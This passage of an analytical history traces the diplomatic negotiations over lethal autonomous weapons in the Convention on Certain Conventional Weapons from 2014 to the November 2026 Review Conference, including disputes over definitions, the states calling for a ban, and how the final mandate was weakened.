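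### The problem of definition

The United Kingdom told the third meeting that it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define". Ellwood's letter gave the practical reason that governments disagreed about whether a ban would cover highly automated weapons they already had.

But the United Kingdom offered its own definition the same week. It defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that would understand what a commander intends and why, and would decide how to achieve it without human oversight. Acheson objected that some governments defined the weapons in such futuristic terms that no system they might develop would qualify. India made a similar complaint about both camps, calling the definitions "self-serving" because they were meant to "prohibit or whitewash" the weapons.

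Two invited experts thought the lack of a definition need not delay a treaty. Gro Nystuen pointed out that negotiators usually settle definitions at the end, and that existing treaties do not describe every category of weapon exhaustively. Richard Moyes of the group Article 36 suggested defining the weapons as systems with elements of autonomy that operate without meaningful human control. The United Kingdom would not have accepted this, since Ellwood thought that what counts as "meaningful" is almost entirely subjective.

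Nystuen's point is a good answer to anyone who refuses to start negotiations, because states usually reach a definition by drafting a treaty. It is less persuasive as a reason to promise a ban in advance. Because Pakistan and Egypt disagreed so widely on the definition, a government could reasonably ask whether it was agreeing to give up its missile defences or only a machine that nobody knew how to build.

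### Possible benefits to civilians

The United States and Israel argued that autonomous weapons might reduce harm to civilians. The United States cited greater precision, and Israel said in 2015 that prudent use might promote compliance with the law. They were the only states at the 2015 meeting to say explicitly that they might acquire fully autonomous weapons. In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016), the American delegation said that its 2012 directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of such weapons.

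In 2015, after speakers had discussed the dignity of people killed by autonomous weapons, Canada asked about the dignity of those whose lives the weapons might save.

In *Making the Case* (2016), Human Rights Watch shares Heyns's doubt that a machine could reliably judge whether an attack was lawful. Some critics of a ban proposed using the weapons only in places like deserts or the deep sea. Human Rights Watch points out that defenders of cluster munitions also described attacks on isolated desert targets, yet armed forces used those munitions in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

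The comparison with cluster munitions gives good reason to doubt that states would use autonomous weapons only in unpopulated areas, but it does not show that these weapons would kill more civilians than human soldiers do. Cluster munitions endanger civilians in towns because they scatter explosives over a wide area. The danger from autonomous weapons would depend on how well they chose their targets. That required technology that did not exist in 2016, so the American and Israeli argument remained unresolved.

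A ban would also not prevent every benefit that opponents mentioned. Ellwood's examples included disaster relief and logistics, which do not involve choosing whom to attack. Better guidance can also make a weapon more precise while a person still selects the target. The opponents' argument is strongest for a weapon that chooses targets better than people can. There was no evidence of such a weapon in 2016, and a government that thought the technology too uncertain to ban had little reason to be confident of its benefits.

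### Weapons that do not exist

More than a dozen states said in April 2016 that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist, and the United Kingdom had said a year earlier that they might never exist. Egypt agreed that they did not exist but asked what was difficult about banning them in advance. It also saw a contradiction in having national policies on weapons that nobody possessed. Mexico likewise described a ban as preventive because the weapons did not yet exist.

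Egypt's reply is sound, because a preemptive ban is meant to come before the weapon exists. A state that does not want the weapon should also lose little by accepting a ban. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom had all said in 2015 that they had no plans to acquire fully autonomous weapons. Their remaining reason for caution was that a treaty that defined these weapons too loosely might also ban others they did want.

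### The April 2016 recommendations

Biontino held three rounds of private consultations on what to recommend to the December Review Conference, and states accepted his fourth draft on the afternoon of 15 April.

The text proposed that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW's usual formal body for working on a weapon. "Open-ended" meant that any interested state could attend, including those outside the treaty. The group would identify the weapons' characteristics and draw up a working definition. It would also consider their legality and ethics, and the risks of an arms race and of armed groups acquiring them. The states left open how long the group should meet, though many favoured about six weeks over 2017 and 2018.

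Under the recommendations, the group would only "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". They did not propose a ban or negotiations on one. On human control, they used the phrase "appropriate human involvement", a compromise between "meaningful human control" and the American phrase. A clause stating that the CCW's work would not prejudge discussions elsewhere may have given Mexico some reassurance.

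Supporters of a ban accepted this without enthusiasm. Cuba agreed "in the spirit of it being a compromise". Pakistan, whose ambassador Tehmina Janjua would preside over the Review Conference, hoped that states would set up the group. That August, Human Rights Watch (2016) told a preparatory meeting that the mandate to find options was the weakest part of the text, since everyone already knew the options and could write them down "in an hour or two".

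Russia objected to more formal talks, calling them premature because states did not yet agree on what they were discussing. According to Just Security, its representative warned that Russia might withdraw from the consensus if the group became more than a place for discussion.

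## The Non-Aligned Movement and the demand for a treaty, 2016 to 2026

Eleven of the 14 states that had called for a ban by April 2016 belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement. Of the other three, Costa Rica and Mexico were observers, and the Holy See was neither a member nor an observer. Governments that did not want to take sides in the Cold War founded the movement in 1961. Its members, mostly developing countries, still agree on common positions and present them at UN meetings. The 11 that had called for a ban were less than a tenth of the movement, which has about 125 members according to Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020).

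### The Review Conference of December 2016

The CCW's parties met from 12 to 16 December 2016 and had to decide whether to set up the Group of Governmental Experts that the April meeting had recommended. Tehmina Janjua of Pakistan presided, and 89 of the 123 parties attended. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Moving forward in 2016*, Russia was the only country that had explicitly refused formal talks. It had expressed "major doubts" about them throughout the year. Dozens of states supported the group, but Russia could have stopped it on its own. Russia gave way at the conference, and the parties agreed to establish the group.

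The modest terms probably made this easier. The group would meet for 10 days in 2017, whereas many states had wanted about six weeks over two years. In *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called this "the bare minimum" for credible progress. The chair would be Amandeep Singh Gill of India, which had not endorsed a ban.

States also supported the expert group for different reasons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted it to focus on best practices and greater openness about national weapons reviews. The campaign hoped for a treaty, because earlier expert groups had led to negotiations on new CCW protocols. Human Rights Watch (2016) called the decision "a major step toward negotiations for a ban". That was optimistic, because the April recommendations did not oblige the group to move from discussing options to negotiating.

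Five more states called for a ban during the conference, bringing the total to 19. Panama, Peru and Argentina did so on 12 December, and Venezuela and Guatemala on 13 December. According to Wareham's later list of first statements, Panama, Peru and Venezuela had not previously stated a view on the weapons in a multilateral forum. Argentina asked for a preemptive prohibition on developing the weapons, which, like Algeria's request, went beyond a ban on their use.

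All five were Latin American, and 12 of the 19 supporters now came from Latin America and the Caribbean, more than a third of the region's 33 states. Four of the five also belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement (Argentina had left in 1991), but the movement's 15 supporters were only about an eighth of its members. A state's region therefore predicted its support for a ban better than its membership in the movement did.

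China did not join the list, but it submitted a position paper in which it found "uncertainties" about whether existing law was adequate. It supported a legally binding instrument and cited the protocol on blinding lasers. According to the campaign, China was the first permanent member of the UN Security Council to conclude that the weapons required new law.

### The movement's call for a treaty

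Human Rights Watch dates the Non-Aligned Movement's calls for a treaty from 2018. That March, Venezuela submitted a working paper on the movement's behalf, which Reaching Critical Will lists as *General principles on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) quotes the paper as calling for a "legally binding international instrument stipulating prohibitions and regulations" on the weapons.

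By then 17 of the movement's members had individually called for a ban, and Pakistan had done so almost five years earlier. The movement followed its most active members but asked for less than they had. Its call for "prohibitions and regulations" left open which weapons a treaty would forbid and which it would only restrict, while Algeria had wanted to outlaw everything from design to use. In April 2018 a group of African states went further than the movement, saying that states should ban weapons "not under human control".

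The working paper also led few other members to make the call themselves. Only five more had done so by October 2019, bringing the total to 22. The campaign left the rest off its list and invited governments to confirm the movement's objectives in national statements. This was the right way to count, because a government can let a common text pass without intending to act on it.

The paper also did not represent all of the movement's roughly 125 members. Venezuela submitted it for the movement "and Other States Parties" to the CCW, which had 125 parties in 2020, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe. Many of the movement's members must therefore have been outside the treaty, as Egypt, Ghana and Zimbabwe were in 2016.

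The movement kept the demand on the agenda. It raised lethal autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2019 and at the CCW's annual meeting the next month. At the 2022 annual meeting, the Non-Aligned Movement (2022) said that states should give the highest priority to controlling "the most sophisticated and destructive conventional weapons". This statement resembles what Pakistan and Cuba had said about military inequality in 2014, and suggests why a ban appealed to countries that expected to face the weapons without owning them.

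The movement had little power to bind its members, as India's case shows. India belonged to the movement but was not on the campaign's list. In April 2018 India, Pakistan, Cuba and Egypt each spoke for themselves in the expert group, while Venezuela spoke for the movement, according to the official report by the United Nations (2018). Human Rights Watch (2024) later named India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the military powers that had repeatedly blocked proposals to negotiate a treaty. India thus helped to prevent the talks that the movement had asked for, and the consensus rule gave its objection more weight than the common position of the other members.

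### Thirty states by October 2019

The list kept growing for nearly three years after the 2016 conference. Wareham dates the additions as follows.

| Date | New supporters of a ban | Total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Panama, Peru, Argentina, Venezuela, Guatemala | 19 |
| November 2017 | Brazil, Iraq, Uganda | 22 |
| April 2018 | Austria, China, Colombia, Djibouti | 26 |
| November 2018 | El Salvador, Morocco | 28 |
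| August 2019 | Jordan | 29 |
| October 2019 | Namibia | 30 |

Austria, which had asked only for a freeze in 2014, was the first European Union member on the list. China was the first major military power on it, but later clarified that it wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development or production. Human Rights Watch found this unsurprising because China was among the countries most advanced in pursuing such weapons.

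China's position had precedents, since Protocol IV and Pakistan's first request in 2013 also left out development and production. But a country that has built and stockpiled autonomous weapons can use them soon after it decides to break a treaty, so its rivals would have good reason to build their own. A ban on use alone would do little about the arms race that Pakistan and the Holy See feared. The campaign marked China with an asterisk, and the total for April 2018 is best read as 25 states and one partial supporter.

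Opposition hardened at the same time. Ortiz reports in *Diplomats Debate Future of 'Killer Robots'* that the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Russia refused any binding instrument at the April 2018 meeting. France and Germany preferred a code of conduct. That August, most states in the expert group wanted a binding instrument, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), but the group could agree only to recommend that it continue exploring options.

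### From a total ban to prohibitions and regulations

In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile, which had all called for a ban, proposed negotiating a treaty to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons, which are selecting and attacking targets. This proposal focused on what people must do, whereas earlier ones had focused on a kind of machine that had no agreed definition.

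In February 2016 Heyns and another UN expert had already recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons "that require no meaningful human control". By 2020 Human Rights Watch treated a ban on fully autonomous weapons as equivalent to a ban on weapons without meaningful human control.

Human Rights Watch (2022) set out the later model in detail. A treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control or that target people. It would regulate all other autonomous weapons so that humans kept control of them. Diplomats and campaigners came to call this the "two-tier approach", and the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, described it as common ground among states.

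This model addresses the strongest objection from the informal meetings, that a ban might cover missile defences already in service. A ship's crew could keep a system that shoots down incoming missiles if they exercised enough control over it. Cuba had suggested something similar for semi-autonomous weapons in April 2016. Negotiators would still have to define how much control is "meaningful".

In 2023 the CCW's parties told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could therefore draft provisions while its members still disagreed about whether to make them binding. From 2024 its Dutch chair revised a "rolling text" after each round of comments. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that this text was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

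The number of states taking this position rose from 46 at the end of 2025 to 76 by 4 September 2026, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring project. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its membership. Much of the increase came from a statement by the African Group in March 2026 and from other states that had not committed themselves before. Automated Decision Research also counts 130 states that have at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument.

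### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, so the Seventh Review Conference had to decide what would follow. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new CCW protocol during 2027. Løvold (2026) points out in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that their proposal did not specify what the protocol would prohibit. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries in the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons.

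The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. By its midpoint 98 states had backed a binding treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. This figure is not comparable with the 19 states of 2016 or the 30 of 2019, which had asked for a ban, because many of the 98 may want mainly regulation. Ziegler (2026) writes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that nearly 100 countries favoured negotiations on "a legally binding ban". A Reuters story in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026), reports instead that about 100 countries wanted binding rules to regulate the weapons, which fits the October proposal better.

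The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". A draft on Friday afternoon referred to a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone could explain because the CCW is already a framework treaty.

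The states that wanted a treaty made further concessions during the night. At about two in the morning they were prepared to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The parties adopted this version early on 21 November and allowed two years for the work.

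The Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward", but ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Løvold concluded that Russia and the United States had obtained a veto over any future move towards binding rules in the CCW. They already had that veto under the consensus rule, but the new mandate contains no commitment that supporters of a treaty could use against the veto.

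The mandate goes further than earlier ones in one respect: it requires the parties to work on an instrument and not only on its elements. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, also expected the work to settle which weapons international humanitarian law allows states to forbid and which they can regulate. His interpretation, which does not bind Russia or any other party, describes the two-tier approach, although the wording for it had disappeared from the text.

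By this time it was late for a preemptive ban. In 2016 more than a dozen states had said that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist, but The News International now reported that delegates were meeting amid growing alarm about the use of these weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

### The original 14 in 2026

All 14 were still on the campaign's list in October 2019, and all except Bolivia, Nicaragua and Zimbabwe attended the CCW's annual meeting the following month. Bolivia had taken part in only one CCW meeting on the weapons, in 2015, where it called for a ban. As of 2020, it had made no other comment on them. Egypt and Ghana attended the 2019 meeting but were still not parties to the CCW.

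Pakistan, Cuba and Mexico have remained the most engaged. Pakistan spoke at least 10 times in the expert group's March 2026 session, more often than any country except Russia and Austria, and Cuba and Mexico each spoke at least five times. Mexico was open to another forum in 2016, but ten years later it was one of the seven sponsors of the proposed CCW protocol. Its sponsorship does not necessarily mean that it now prefers the CCW, since an attempt there might also show other governments whether they need a different forum.

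Chile backed the proposed treaty on human control in 2018, and in 2024 it joined Costa Rica, Ecuador, Palestine and 10 other states in a joint submission to a United Nations report on the weapons. Cuba and Egypt sent their own submissions. Algeria supported negotiations in 2026 through the African Group. The pope has called for strong and binding rules, consistent with the Holy See's position since 2014.

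Pakistan told the November conference that it faced "one defining decision that makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". The parties put off deciding whether the instrument would be binding, thirteen years after Pakistan first raised the idea of a ban.
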